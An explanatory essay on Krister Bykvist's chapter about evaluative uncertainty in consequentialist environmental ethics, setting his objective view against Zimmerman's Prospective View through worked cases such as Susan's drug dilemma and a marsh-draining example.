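# Krister Bykvist on Evaluative Uncertainty in Consequentialist Environmental Ethics

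## What evaluative uncertainty is and what Bykvist's chapter asks

Evaluative uncertainty means not knowing how good or bad an outcome is, even when one knows the facts about it. A person can know exactly how many pigs a farm will slaughter next year but have no firm idea how bad that is. Krister Bykvist's *Evaluative Uncertainty, Environmental Ethics, and Consequentialism* (2013) is a book chapter about what someone in that position should do. In the chapter's abstract, Bykvist asks two questions. What should people do if they think human and animal lives are both valuable, but are unsure how valuable humans are compared with animals? And what should they do if they take the risk of human extinction seriously, but are unsure how bad extinction would be?

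The person asking the first question already accepts that animals matter, and the person asking the second already accepts that extinction could happen. Both are unsure how much value is at stake, and a choice between two policies can easily depend on that.

The problem is most serious for consequentialists, because they judge acts by the value of their consequences. Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has better consequences. (Avram Hiller and Leonard Kahn give a slightly stricter version in their *Introduction* to the volume that contains the chapter, where the right act must have better consequences than every alternative. They set ties aside in a note.) To apply the view, a person needs to know what each available act would lead to and how good those results would be. Act consequentialism yields an answer in every situation, but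 ordinary people rarely if ever know what it is, because they lack both kinds of knowledge. Bykvist calls this the "ignorance challenge" in *Consequentialism, Ignorance, and Uncertainty* (2020).

Bykvist describes choosing the act with the highest expected value as one of the most popular ways for consequentialists to deal with missing facts. An act's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In an example from Bykvist's essay *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism*, Julia is wondering whether to speed around a blind corner, and thinks there is a 0.2 chance that someone is crossing the road. Speeding has a value of −20 if someone is there and 15 if nobody is. Driving slowly has a value of 10 either way.

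- Speeding: (0.2 × −20) + (0.8 × 15) = 8
- Driving slowly: (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 10) = 10

So Julia should slow down, even though the road is probably clear. The numbers are only illustrative, and Bykvist adds that maximizing expected value in all situations is controversial. But calculating expected value requires values like the −20, 15 and 10 used here, and evaluative uncertainty is uncertainty about such values.

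### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

Climate change involves both sorts of doubt. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2012), an article from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that if climate ethics can offer advice to people who are unsure how far temperatures will rise, it should also offer advice to people who are unsure how much future generations matter.

The second doubt can remain even when the forecast is certain. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), in which Bykvist later returned to the subject with William MacAskill and Toby Ord, opens with such a case. A government is deciding whether to tax carbon emissions, and its members know everything that would happen as a result. The tax would make people alive now worse off, because they would burn less oil and coal and produce less, but it would slow climate change and make future people better off. The members still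 can't decide, because they don't know how to weigh the interests of future people against those of present people.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the tax takes 10 units of welfare from present people and gives future people 15. If a unit of future welfare counts the same as a present one, the tax leaves the world 5 units better. If it counts half as much, the gain shrinks to 7.5 and the tax does more harm than good. The tax does more good than harm only if the weight on future welfare is above two thirds. A better climate model would not help the members decide, since their forecast is already perfect. They have a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each hypothesis about the weight. One member might have a credence of 0.7 that future welfare counts equally and 0.3 that it counts half as much.

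In real cases, people often have factual and evaluative doubts at once and don't separate them. Bykvist's example is shrimps. Whether shrimps can feel pain is a factual question that biologists may answer. But even someone who knew all the facts could be unsure whether people may kill an animal for a small gain. Someone who says "I don't know how much shrimps matter" could be expressing either doubt. Extinction also raises both kinds of question. People can be unsure how likely it is and what sort of lives it would prevent, which are factual matters, and also how bad it would be to lose those lives, which is an evaluative one.

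Moral uncertainty is broader than evaluative uncertainty. It means not knowing what one morally ought to do, for some reason other than ignorance of the facts, and that reason need not be doubt about the value of outcomes. MacAskill and colleagues describe Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. She might be quite sure that the nets do more good than the dinner and still wonder whether she has to buy them. A convinced act consequentialist could not have this doubt, because on that view she ought to choose the better outcome. Once she knows the facts, any remaining doubt about what to do has to come from doubt about value.

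Writers on this topic use its terms differently. Hiller and Kahn describe Bykvist's subject as "moral uncertainty" about what things have value. Joe Horton and Jacob Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, define evaluative uncertainty as uncertainty about values or reasons, which would cover Alice as well. They also report a recent explosion of interest in the topic. When Bykvist wrote the chapter, debates about consequentialism and the environment had paid far more attention to uncertainty about facts than to uncertainty about values. Even in 2020, MacAskill and colleagues counted only one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt at length with decisions under moral uncertainty.

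### The volume and its rival accounts of value

Bykvist is Professor of Practical Philosophy at Stockholm University and a research leader at the Institute for Futures Studies. According to his profile page on the institute's website, he taught at Oxford from 2001 to 2013, and his main research concerns responsibility to future generations, moral and evaluative uncertainty, and the nature of value. The chapter combines these interests.

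Bykvist's paper is chapter 7 (pages 122 to 135) of Hiller, Ilea and Kahn's *Consequentialism and Environmental Ethics*, a Routledge collection meant to connect environmental ethics with the best current work in ethical theory. The publisher's copyright date is 2014, though library records often date the book to 2013. Some later works, including *Moral Uncertainty*, cite the chapter under a different title, "Evaluative Uncertainty and Consequentialist Environmental Ethics".

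Hiller and Kahn open their introduction with a 1973 thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Sylvan. The last people on Earth know that humanity will die out with them. For fun, they destroy all the forests and kill all the wild animals. Sylvan thought they would be acting wrongly, and concluded that ethics centred on human beings could not explain why. Some philosophers responded by building entirely new theories, but Hiller and Kahn would rather adapt an existing one, consequentialism. They think it is correct, and nothing in it requires that only humans count. They don't require their contributors to agree, and several argue against consequentialism in their chapters.

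To explain what the last people did wrong, a consequentialist needs an account of what was valuable in the things they destroyed. Five of the book's eleven chapters deal with value, and they disagree. They have to reckon with Peter Singer, who isn't a contributor. As Hiller explains in *Consequentialism in Environmental Ethics*, a handbook survey of the field, Singer holds that value lies only in the experiences of sentient beings, those that can feel. On this view, forests and wetlands matter because animals need them. Robin Attfield extends value to every living thing, arguing that each has a good of its own to pursue, but he ranks creatures with higher capacities, such as the capacity for autonomous action, above the rest. In his own chapter, Hiller defends the view that whole systems, including ecosystems, have value beyond the goods of the individuals in them. Alan Carter thinks there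 are several kinds of value, which people have to weigh against one another.

An old dispute that Hiller retells gives an idea of what is at stake. In 1913 Gifford Pinchot, who had been the first head of the US Forest Service and was an avowed utilitarian, testified to Congress in favour of damming the Hetch Hetchy Valley in Yosemite to supply San Francisco with water. Pinchot weighed the city's needs against the delight of the few people who would visit the valley each year, and found the case for the dam overwhelming. On Singer's account the sum would also have to include the animals living there. On Attfield's it would include the trees, and on Hiller's the damage to the valley as a system. Nobody in this imagined argument needs to dispute a single fact about the dam. (The Sierra Club, which opposed it, wanted national parks "held forever inviolate". No consequentialist can promise that,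 whatever value a valley has.)

Choosing one of these accounts would not remove the uncertainty either. A person may be sure that a chimpanzee counts for more than a blade of grass, and a human for more than a chimpanzee, without knowing how much more. Martin Peterson's 2014 review of *Consequentialism and Environmental Ethics* illustrates Bykvist's problem with someone who accepts that non-humans have value in their own right but can't say how a human life compares with that of a pig or a dolphin.

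Bykvist's chapter belongs to the second part of the book, on decision-making, which Hiller and Kahn introduce by asking what people should do if the questions of the first part remain open. Bykvist does not try to settle the dispute about value. His chapter follows one by Alan Holland, who argues that environmental problems are so large and open-ended that nobody can work out the consequences when the decision has to be made, and that a consequentialist framework will therefore rarely be acceptable for them. Bykvist sees a parallel difficulty in doubt about values but draws a milder conclusion. Hiller and Kahn report his thesis that this difficulty requires no radical change to traditional consequentialism, and that the framework is still appropriate once we distinguish what is morally right from what is rational.

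This picture of the chapter comes from several published descriptions. Bykvist's own abstract gives the chapter's questions and the position it attacks, that consequentialists can cope with evaluative uncertainty only by building the agent's evidence about values into the theory. The thesis comes from the editors. Peterson's review identifies Michael Zimmerman as the philosopher Bykvist criticizes, outlines the objection and quotes a sentence of the reply. A few later papers also discuss the argument. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) is less direct evidence. It says that one section of its first chapter draws "to some extent" on Bykvist's chapter and on his paper "How to Do Wrong Knowingly and Get Away with It" (2011), but it does not mark which parts come from which. An argument that appears only in the 2020 book is therefore poor evidence of what Bykvist wrote in 2014.

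### Two cases

Much of the debate centres on a medical example from Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection* (1991), an article on whether consequentialists can justify favouring their friends and family. Holly Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, traces the example's structure to Donald Regan, who published a version in 1980. In MacAskill and colleagues' version, Susan, a doctor, has a patient called Greg, who has either condition A or condition C. Her credence in each is 0.5, and she can't find out more. She has three drugs.

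| | Greg has condition A | Greg has condition C |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure | Death |
| Drug B | Almost complete cure | Almost complete cure |
| Drug C | Death | Complete cure |

Greg has condition C, so drug C would cure him, but Susan doesn't know that. In Zimmerman's version of the case, which Smith reproduces, a complete cure has a value of 50, a partial cure 40 and death −100. Drugs A and C therefore each have an expected value of −25, and drug B has 40. Drug B looks like the only sensible choice, yet Susan can be certain that it isn't the best one, because either A or C would do better. This is called a Jackson case, a choice in which the sensible option is known not to be the best, and each option that might be best might also be disastrous. Zimmerman uses such cases to argue that what people ought to do depends on their evidence about values as well as facts.

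The second case has the same structure, but the doubt is about value. It is "Susan and the Medicine—II" from *Moral Uncertainty*. A footnote there cites a similar case by Zimmerman and also refers readers to Bykvist's chapter, but this doesn't show that the chapter included this particular case. Susan now has one vial of the drug and two patients with the same fatal condition, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. If Anne gets all of the drug, she survives with a disability, at half the welfare she would have in full health. If Charlotte gets all of it, she recovers completely. If Susan splits it, both survive with slightly less than half the welfare they would have in full health.

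Susan is sure that welfare should be added up, but unsure whether to include Charlotte's. Her credence is 0.5 that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and 0.5 that it has the same value as human welfare. The last two columns give the total on each hypothesis.

| | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Total if chimpanzees count for nothing | Total if chimpanzees count fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
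| All to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the drug is not the best option on either hypothesis. It falls 1 unit short of the best option on the first and 2 units short on the second, so MacAskill and colleagues class it as slightly wrong on both. Giving everything to one patient is permissible on one hypothesis but extremely wrong on the other, where it falls 50 units short.

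In Greg's case, a blood test would in principle have ended the doubt. Here Susan already knows what will happen to both patients whatever she does, and she couldn't learn how much a chimpanzee's welfare is worth by running tests on Charlotte. More reflection might help, but she has to act now. In the story, chimpanzee welfare does in fact count as much as human welfare. So for an act consequentialist, the right act is to give the whole vial to Charlotte, but Susan has no way of knowing this.

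## Which standard decides whether an environmental choice was right

Michael Zimmerman disagrees with the act consequentialist about what Susan ought to do. He thinks she ought to split the drug and would be wrong to give it all to Charlotte, whatever a chimpanzee's welfare is in fact worth. The same disagreement comes up whenever people must decide what to do with a forest or a species without knowing how much it is worth.

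### Zimmerman's prospective view

Zimmerman (2006), in *Is Moral Obligation Objective or Subjective?*, asks whether obligation is about maximizing actual value, expected value, or what the agent takes to be the most value. He rejects actual and perceived value and defends a refined version of expected value. His book *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) turns this into a contest between three views, which Smith sets out:

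- **Objective View:** people ought to do whatever is in fact the best thing they can do.
- **Subjective View:** people ought to do whatever they believe is best.
- **Prospective View:** people ought to do whatever has the greatest expectable value for them.

The Subjective View makes it too easy to act rightly. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, points out that this view would make any act right, however vile, if the agent believed it was the most suitable thing to do. The Prospective View avoids this problem because it judges acts by the agent's evidence rather than the agent's beliefs.

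To calculate expected value, one needs a single value for each outcome. Expectable value allows several, one for each hypothesis about what is valuable, and weights them by how probable the hypotheses are:

Expectable value of an act = Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i) × p(j) × vⱼ(i)

Here i runs over the possible outcomes of the act and j over the value hypotheses. p(i) is the probability of outcome i, p(j) is the probability that hypothesis j is correct, and vⱼ(i) is the value of outcome i according to hypothesis j. (Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that learning which outcome will happen wouldn't change how likely each value hypothesis is.)

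Suppose a council can drain a marsh to make farmland worth 10 to the people who will use it (all figures here are invented). There is a 0.5 chance that draining the marsh will wipe out a rare frog. On the evidence, the probability is 0.6 that the frog has no value in its own right and 0.4 that wiping it out would be a loss of 60.

| | Frog has no value in its own right (0.6) | Losing the frog is a loss of 60 (0.4) |
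|---|---|---|
| Frog survives (0.5) | 10 | 10 |
| Frog dies out (0.5) | 10 | −50 |

The expectable value of draining the marsh is (0.3 × 10) + (0.2 × 10) + (0.3 × 10) + (0.2 × −50) = −2. Leaving it alone has a value of 0, so on the Prospective View the council ought to leave it alone. That holds even if the frog would have survived or is in fact worthless. In Susan's case, splitting the drug has an expectable value of (0.5 × 49) + (0.5 × 98) = 73.5, compared with 50 for giving it all to either patient.

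The probabilities here are evidential, meaning that each is the degree of belief warranted by the agent's evidence. This may differ from the agent's actual confidence. If the evidence warrants a probability of 0.4 that frogs matter, the probability remains 0.4 even for a councillor who is certain that they don't.

Zimmerman treats the sum as an approximation. His considered view is that people ought to take "the best bet regarding the actual values at stake" (quoted in Kiesewetter 2018, *What kind of perspectivism?*), which may differ from the option with the highest expectable value. A prospect such as human extinction might be so momentous that it outweighs everything else in the sum, however improbable it is. Two probabilities of 0.4 can also rest on evidence of very different quality. Consistency may sometimes require a person to act against expected utility.

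Peterson calls the position that Bykvist attacks "Value Vacillator Consequentialism" and credits Zimmerman with the name, probably by mistake. Smith and Kiesewetter both use the term "Prospective View", and Zimmerman does not present it as a form of consequentialism. He wants Kantians to be able to accept it too, by replacing good consequences with their own account of what matters morally. Bykvist may well have coined the label himself for the consequentialist version.

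### The argument from conscientiousness

Ordinary ignorance doesn't refute the Objective View. Littlejohn, in *Living with Uncertainty*, a critical notice that shares its title with Zimmerman's book, imagines a doctor whose evidence indicates that a certain drug will cure a patient completely. The evidence is misleading and the drug kills him. A defender of the Objective View can say that the doctor made an excusable mistake while trying to do what was best. But this defence isn't available in a Jackson case, where the doctor who chooses the safe drug knows perfectly well that it isn't the best one. Zimmerman builds his main argument on such cases:

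1. In a Jackson case, a morally conscientious person chooses the safe option, knowing that some other option is better.
2. A morally conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong.
3. So the safe option is not wrong.
4. If the Objective View were true, the safe option would be wrong, because it is not the best.
5. So the Objective View is false.

Steps 1 and 2 show only that the conscientious person doesn't *believe* the safe option is wrong. To reach step 3, Zimmerman also has to assume that she isn't mistaken about what makes acts wrong.

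Greg's case would take him only as far as expected value. To bring in evidence about values, he needs a case like that of Anne and Charlotte, where Susan knows all the facts. If her obligation depended on the true values, she would know that splitting the drug was wrong, since it isn't the best option on either hypothesis. Yet it seems to be what a conscientious person would do. The three standards come apart like this:

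| What makes an act right | Greg | Anne and Charlotte |
|---|---|---|
| Highest actual value | Drug C | All to Charlotte |
| Highest expected value, using the true values | Drug B | All to Charlotte |
| Highest expectable value | Drug B | Split the drug |

Smith notes that most philosophers who share Zimmerman's general approach haven't followed him in making obligation depend on uncertainty about values. Littlejohn gives a reason not to, using an admittedly unrealistic medical case. A father is choosing between two vaccines that protect his daughter equally well against cervical cancer. One also protects her against HPV, and he counts this against it because it would make premarital sex safer. Littlejohn can't say what maximizes expectable value given the father's distorted outlook, but is confident that he fails his daughter. The more mistaken someone is about what is good, the more wrongdoing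 the Prospective View may permit.

Zimmerman can reply that the father's prejudice is not evidence, but then he needs to explain what evidence about value is. Someone raised among people who all treated animals as tools has a lot of testimony that animals don't matter. If that testimony counts as evidence, that person may have no obligation to spare animals.

### Bykvist's objection

As Peterson reports it, Bykvist objects that Zimmerman has misidentified what makes acts right. Whether it is wrong to drain the marsh depends on what happens to the frog and how bad that is. A biologist's survey or a philosopher's argument about the value of species can help the council find out whether draining is wrong, but neither can make it wrong. Bykvist proposes that we "stick to traditional consequentialism" and accept that people who are unsure how much something is worth are often also unsure which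 act is right, and that whatever they choose may turn out to be wrong.

The way people investigate moral questions gives this objection some support. Suppose the council orders another study of the marsh, and the results support the opposite choice. It would be natural to say that the council now has a better idea of what it ought to have been doing all along. On the Prospective View, the council was right about its old obligation, and the new evidence has given it a different one. Advice raises a similar difficulty. In Littlejohn's example, an adviser who knows which of the risky drugs is the cure tells the doctor to use it, and seems to be disagreeing with her belief that she ought to choose the safe drug. If obligations depend on the evidence of the person acting, the doctor was right until the adviser spoke.

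But the objection also counts against expected-value consequentialism, even when nobody has doubts about value. Suppose the road was clear when Julia slowed down at the blind corner. Speeding would then have had a better result, so if rightness depends on what actually happens, Julia acted wrongly. Her evidence about the road is not a feature of the road, just as her evidence about the value of pedestrians is not a feature of pedestrians.

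Bykvist can accept this. Peterson's summary of the objection covers evidence for both "factual and evaluative hypotheses", and Kiesewetter lists Bykvist's 2011 paper among works that deny that obligation depends on what the agent knows. On this reading, traditional consequentialism holds that actual consequences determine whether an act is right, and expected value belongs to the theory of rational choice. The chapter's abstract is less clear because it states the expected-value rule in terms of what we "ought" to do. If that is a moral "ought", and if Bykvist accepts the rule, he needs to explain why evidence about whether the frog will survive can make an act right when evidence about the frog's value can't.

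If a consequentialist explained this with objective chances, such as the chance that an atom will decay within the hour, the explanation wouldn't justify giving Greg drug B. Objective chances are part of how the world is, whatever anyone's evidence, but Greg already has condition C, and the 0.5 describes only what Susan knows. It is also hard to see how "frogs matter" could have an objective chance.

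Zimmerman also objects to separating what is right from what is sensible. In the 2007 paper he argues that someone who wonders what she ought to do is asking one question. Telling her that she objectively ought to do one thing and subjectively ought to do another doesn't help, because she will still want to know which to do. Bykvist can tell her to do the rational thing and explain that rightness is a separate matter she is in no position to settle. In his essay on uncertainty and utilitarianism, Bykvist leaves open whether this rational "ought" is the same as a subjective moral one.

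### Degrees of rightness

Bykvist also mentions, without developing it, the idea that acts can be more or less right. In Peterson's formulation, an act is right to a high degree if, given our uncertainty about values, it is highly probable that no alternative has higher expected utility. This ranks the options badly in Susan's case. Giving everything to Anne is best on one hypothesis and giving everything to Charlotte is best on the other, so each is right to degree 0.5. Splitting the drug is the sensible option, but it is right to degree 0 because it isn't best on either hypothesis.

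Degrees of rightness could instead depend on how good an act is. Zimmerman notes in the 2007 paper that one could state the Objective View this way, though W. D. Ross, whose theory he is discussing, rejected the idea for overall rightness. Splitting the drug achieves 98 of a possible 100 units, so it would be very nearly right. Because this version doesn't mention evidence, Bykvist's objection doesn't apply to it. But giving everything to Charlotte would still be more right, and Susan would have no way of knowing that.

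Peterson sees that if degrees of rightness depend on evidential probabilities, evidence is again part of what makes acts right. To avoid this, he proposes a special kind of evaluative probability, different from physical chances, degrees of belief and evidential support, and includes it among the features that make acts right. He argues that philosophers already accept several interpretations of probability, so they could add one that suits this purpose.

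It is hard to see where the probabilities would come from. MacAskill and colleagues hold that fundamental moral truths are necessarily true. If they are right, and chimpanzee welfare has full value, then it could not have lacked that value. A probability of 0.5 can describe Susan's ignorance, but apart from her beliefs and evidence, the obvious probability for a necessary truth is 1. Assigning 1 to the true hypothesis and 0 to the others would just give us the true values again.

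### Can a conscientious person knowingly do wrong?

If Bykvist keeps the Objective View, he has to reject a step in Zimmerman's argument. MacAskill and colleagues reject step 2. The published descriptions of the 2014 chapter don't mention this reply, so it is safest to credit it to the 2020 book. There the authors distinguish two principles:

- **Constraint 1:** someone who acts conscientiously does not deliberately do what she believes to be wrong.
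- **Constraint 2:** someone who acts conscientiously does not deliberately do what she believes to be wrong *rather than something she believes to be right*.

Constraint 1 is step 2 of Zimmerman's argument, though he calls it "Constraint #2". The authors think it sounds plausible because people confuse it with Constraint 2. Someone who believes that one act is wrong usually also believes that some alternative is right, and then the two principles agree. Susan knows that splitting the drug is slightly wrong, but she doesn't believe that any alternative is right, since she has a credence of only 0.5 that giving it all to Charlotte is right. Constraint 2 therefore allows her to split it.

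Bykvist calls Constraint 2 uncontroversial, but whether it is depends on how sure someone must be to count as believing something. Suppose Susan's credence that chimpanzee welfare counts fully rises to 0.9. She might well say she now believes Charlotte should get the whole vial. Yet if we use her credences as the probabilities, giving it all to Charlotte has an expectable value of 90, while splitting it has (0.1 × 49) + (0.9 × 98) = 93.1. A cautious Susan would still split the drug, choosing an act she knows is wrong over one she believes is right. Giving everything to Charlotte would have the higher expectable value only if Susan's credence passed about 0.96.

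So Constraint 2 is safe only if believing means being very nearly certain. MacAskill and colleagues seem committed to reading "believing" that way. Later in the book, they point out that their own account of choice under moral uncertainty is inconsistent with the principle that a conscientious person never does what she is almost certain is wrong when she is almost certain that something else is right.

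Smith (2011) raises a similar objection to Constraint 1. Suppose a doctor in a Jackson case has evidence that gives the Objective View a probability of 0.9998. If she gives the safe drug, there is a 0.9998 chance that she is doing wrong. Zimmerman allows conscientious people to run such risks, and Smith thinks the doctor should still choose the safe drug, even if the probability is 0.99998. But if the doctor simply believes that giving the safe drug is wrong, Constraint 1 forbids her to choose it. Smith can't see what would justify treating the two cases differently.

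Smith's other objection uses Zimmerman's argument against the Prospective View itself. Harry is treating a patient, Renee, for a tremor. He can do nothing, in which case she might lose the use of her right foot, or he can choose one of two treatments that might cost her the use of a hand. He doesn't know any of the probabilities. The worst possible result has a value of −30 if he does nothing, and −110 or −160 if he treats her. A reliable senior colleague then tells him that doing nothing would not maximize expectable value. (On figures that Harry never sees, its expectable value is −24, while one of the treatments scores 7.)

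Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would do nothing, because he wouldn't risk Renee's hand. But on the Prospective View, he would know he was doing wrong. By Zimmerman's reasoning, we should therefore replace the Prospective View with a rule that people should make the worst possible outcome as mild as they can. A harder case would presumably refute that rule too, and so on. Smith concludes that Zimmerman's argument is defective and can't establish any theory of obligation.

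### The dispute after 2014

In *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (2014), Zimmerman conceded that a conscientious Harry would do nothing, and he revised his view to fit. On the revised view, obligation depends only on evidence the agent has actually availed herself of. Harry has never worked out the probabilities, so they no longer affect what he ought to do.

Bykvist (2018), in *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman's Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, attacks the new version of Zimmerman's view on three grounds. He argues that it has very troubling implications, which conflict with all traditional moral theories and with Zimmerman's own earlier view. Suppose a farmer has heard pigs scream all his life but has never asked whether their pain matters. He has plenty of evidence that it does, but he hasn't availed himself of it. On the new version, the pigs' pain therefore seems to have no bearing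 on his obligations, though it could still count on the earlier one.

Bykvist also argues that Zimmerman should give up Constraint 1, because a conscientious person facing a Jackson case about morality itself can rationally choose an option that is guaranteed to be wrong. He thinks Zimmerman never clearly and coherently distinguishes the Prospective View from the Objective View.

Kiesewetter raises a related worry in the same issue of the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*. Zimmerman defines the Objective View as the claim that people ought to do what is best in terms of what matters morally. If "what matters morally" means a value independent of our obligations, many Kantians will reject the definition, because they don't think that rightness comes from value. If it means only "whatever makes acts obligatory", the Objective View is trivially true, and Zimmerman can hardly reject it. Consequentialists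 can ignore this dilemma because they believe in a value independent of obligation, and for them the distinction between actual and expectable value is clear enough.

Kiesewetter, however, agrees with Zimmerman against Bykvist that obligation depends on what people are in a position to know. But he would explain this by the reasons available to them, without requiring them to maximize any kind of value. Zimmerman answered his critics in the same issue with *In Defense of Prospectivism about Moral Obligation* (2018).

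Some of this disagreement may be verbal. Peter Graham, another defender of the Objective View, holds that conscientious people balance fulfilling their obligations against avoiding the worst wrongs, so they may choose an act they believe to be wrong. Zimmerman replied in the 2014 book that Graham's view differs from his own only in terminology. Holly Smith has since built on this reply, arguing that if Graham's theory recommends different acts from Zimmerman's, those recommendations are implausible, and if it recommends the same acts, it doesn't seriously challenge Zimmerman's view.

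Bykvist could face the same charge, since he and Zimmerman can both advise Susan to split the drug. But they would still disagree about compensation afterwards. According to Littlejohn, Zimmerman holds that people violate others' rights by exposing them to risks, not by harming them as such. This seems to imply that someone who causes harm owes compensation only if the act was risky from their own point of view. Suppose a factory releases a chemical that all the evidence suggests is harmless, and it poisons a river and the villagers who fish there. On the Prospective View, the owners did nothing wrong, and it seems they owe the villagers nothing. If traditional consequentialism is correct and the release was not the best available option, the owners did wrong, though they may not be to blame. The villagers could then at least argue that the owners should pay for the damage because they wrongly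 caused it.

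## How to choose rationally when values are in doubt

Susan can't tell which option is right, but she still has to decide what to do with the drug. The second half of Bykvist's answer is about which choice would be rational for her.

Peterson reports that, on Bykvist's view, only actual results make acts right. If so, it's not obvious why anyone should maximize expected value. Field gives Bykvist's reason for doing so in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, a paper on taking moral risks.

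According to Field, Bykvist thinks that in a Jackson case the morally right option is the one with the best actual result. But a morally conscientious person wants to promote moral value and avoid moral disvalue, so it is rational for her to choose the safe option, which maximizes expected moral value. Hiller and Kahn mention this distinction between what is right and what is rational.

Suppose the council left its marsh alone, and the frog would in fact have survived the draining. Then draining would have been right, so the council acted wrongly. But its choice was still rational, because leaving the marsh alone had the higher expectable value.

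### What a morally conscientious agent would choose

MacAskill and colleagues give the fullest statement of this idea in their 2020 book. They take rationality to depend on a person's beliefs and preferences, and they describe a morally conscientious agent who tries her best to find out what is right, prefers doing right to doing wrong, and cares more about serious wrongs than minor ones. If two acts are both right, she is normally indifferent between them. Given these preferences, she can use ordinary decision theory to decide what to do, with hypotheses about value in place of hypotheses about the weather or a patient's illness.

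Some choices require no calculation. Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy just as much. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she isn't sure. The risotto is permissible whether or not animal welfare matters morally, while the foie gras might be wrong, so a conscientious Jane orders the risotto.

Susan's choice is harder because every option might be wrong. This table shows how far each one falls short of the best available total.

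| | Chimpanzees count for nothing | Chimpanzees count fully | Average shortfall at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Split | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 50 | 0 | 25 |

Minimizing the average shortfall is equivalent to maximizing the expected total, which is 73.5 for splitting the drug and 50 for each of the other options.

Now let p be Susan's credence that chimpanzee welfare counts fully, so that her credence that it counts for nothing is 1 − p. The expected totals are:

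- All to Anne: 50
- Split: 49(1 − p) + 98p = 49 + 49p
- All to Charlotte: 100p

Splitting beats giving everything to Anne when 49 + 49p is more than 50, so when p is above 1/49, or about 0.02. It beats giving everything to Charlotte when 49 + 49p is more than 100p, so when p is below 49/51, or about 0.96. Susan should therefore split the drug unless she is nearly certain one way or the other. Splitting is rational throughout this range, even though her credence that it is the best option should be zero, because it never falls far short of the best option.

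Suppose instead that Susan were certain that chimpanzee welfare counts exactly half as much as human welfare. The totals would again be 50, 73.5 and 50, and she would again split the drug, but this time she would know that splitting was right. An act with the same total can therefore be right in one case and certainly wrong in another, which is a good reason for Bykvist not to use the total to determine whether an act is right.

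The exact range from 0.02 to 0.96 depends on more than conscientiousness, and it holds only if a unit of Anne's welfare is worth the same on both hypotheses. A conscientious agent cares more about grave wrongs, but the definition doesn't specify how much more. Compared with giving everything to Anne, splitting loses 1 unit on one hypothesis and gains 48 on the other. At equal credence, Susan only needs to care more about the larger difference to prefer splitting. When p is 0.03, she needs to care far more about it, and maximizing expected value means caring exactly 48 times as much. MacAskill and colleagues leave this trade-off open in their first chapter and argue for maximizing expected choiceworthiness in the second.

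### Is there a second question to answer?

Some philosophers would say that Susan ought to do whatever is right, regardless of her doubts about value. MacAskill and colleagues reply that "ought" must have another sense. If it had only one, the conclusion that Susan ought to split the drug would contradict both hypotheses she takes seriously. Yet when we draw that conclusion, we don't think she should change her mind about chimpanzees.

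They add a case in which Susan can pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who will have thought hard about the value of animals. It seems she ought to buy it. Yet on either hypothesis, buying the letter and then helping the right patient is $5 worse than helping that patient without it. Someone who cares only about which act is in fact best can't explain why she should buy the letter.

Opponents raise several objections to this second "ought". The replies below come from the 2020 book unless another source is named. The published descriptions of the 2014 chapter don't show whether Bykvist had already made these replies.

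### Caring about rightness as such

Brian Weatherson objects that the conscientious agent is a moral fetishist, because she cares about rightness itself. He thinks a good person cares about things like keeping promises and helping people in need.

MacAskill and colleagues answer with an example in which an agent chooses between two buttons without knowing what either does. Under one moral theory, pressing either button is right, but under another, pressing the second is wrong. The agent can judge the options only by their rightness, and pressing the first button seems the sensible choice.

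The button example is weaker than it looks. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, discusses a similar case, in which a trusted adviser thinks pressing a button might be gravely wrong. Harman agrees that one shouldn't press it, but only because the adviser's warning is evidence that the button might kill or injure someone. On this explanation, the agent is worried about people getting hurt, which a critic of fetishism doesn't object to.

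A better reply is that people can care about both. Someone who becomes convinced that factory farming is wrong should start to care about the animals for their own sake, and a concern to act rightly can lead her to do so. Weatherson also allows that a person may avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free riding, so he should allow Susan to worry that Charlotte's life might be worth as much as Anne's. She can do this without thinking about rightness. The fetishism objection therefore has little force against doubts about value, even if it applies to someone torn between utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

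Weatherson could still say that a good person would be moved by what is really valuable, not by what she thinks might be. His example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery even though he is convinced this is wrong. MacAskill and colleagues reply that we can assess people both by how well their preferences fit their moral beliefs and by how well they respond to what actually matters. Huck does badly on the first and well on the second. This seems right, but only the first kind of assessment can help Susan decide, since she doesn't know what actually matters.

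### Doubts about how to handle doubt

Susan might also be unsure how to deal with her uncertainty. Suppose her credence that chimpanzees count fully is 0.99. Giving everything to Charlotte then has an expected total of 99, compared with 97.51 for splitting. But if she follows a more cautious rule and makes the worst possible shortfall as small as she can, she will still split. If she doesn't know which rule is rational, she seems to need a further rule for choosing between them, and she could be unsure about that one too.

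MacAskill and colleagues point out that even if a person could be uncertain at any given level, it wouldn't follow that she could be uncertain at every level at once. Human minds are limited, and it's hard to say what even fourth-level uncertainty would be. They suggest that people go up the levels until they reach one where they are not uncertain, then follow the correct theory for that level. Someone who has never considered a level counts as not uncertain about it.

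This stops the regress for ordinary people, but Susan would need a third-level theory to choose between her two rules, and the book doesn't supply one. The authors also admit that their scheme has no answer for someone who is uncertain at every level. They can fairly say that others share this problem, because anyone who believes in rational choice has to say what people should do when they are unsure what makes a choice rational.

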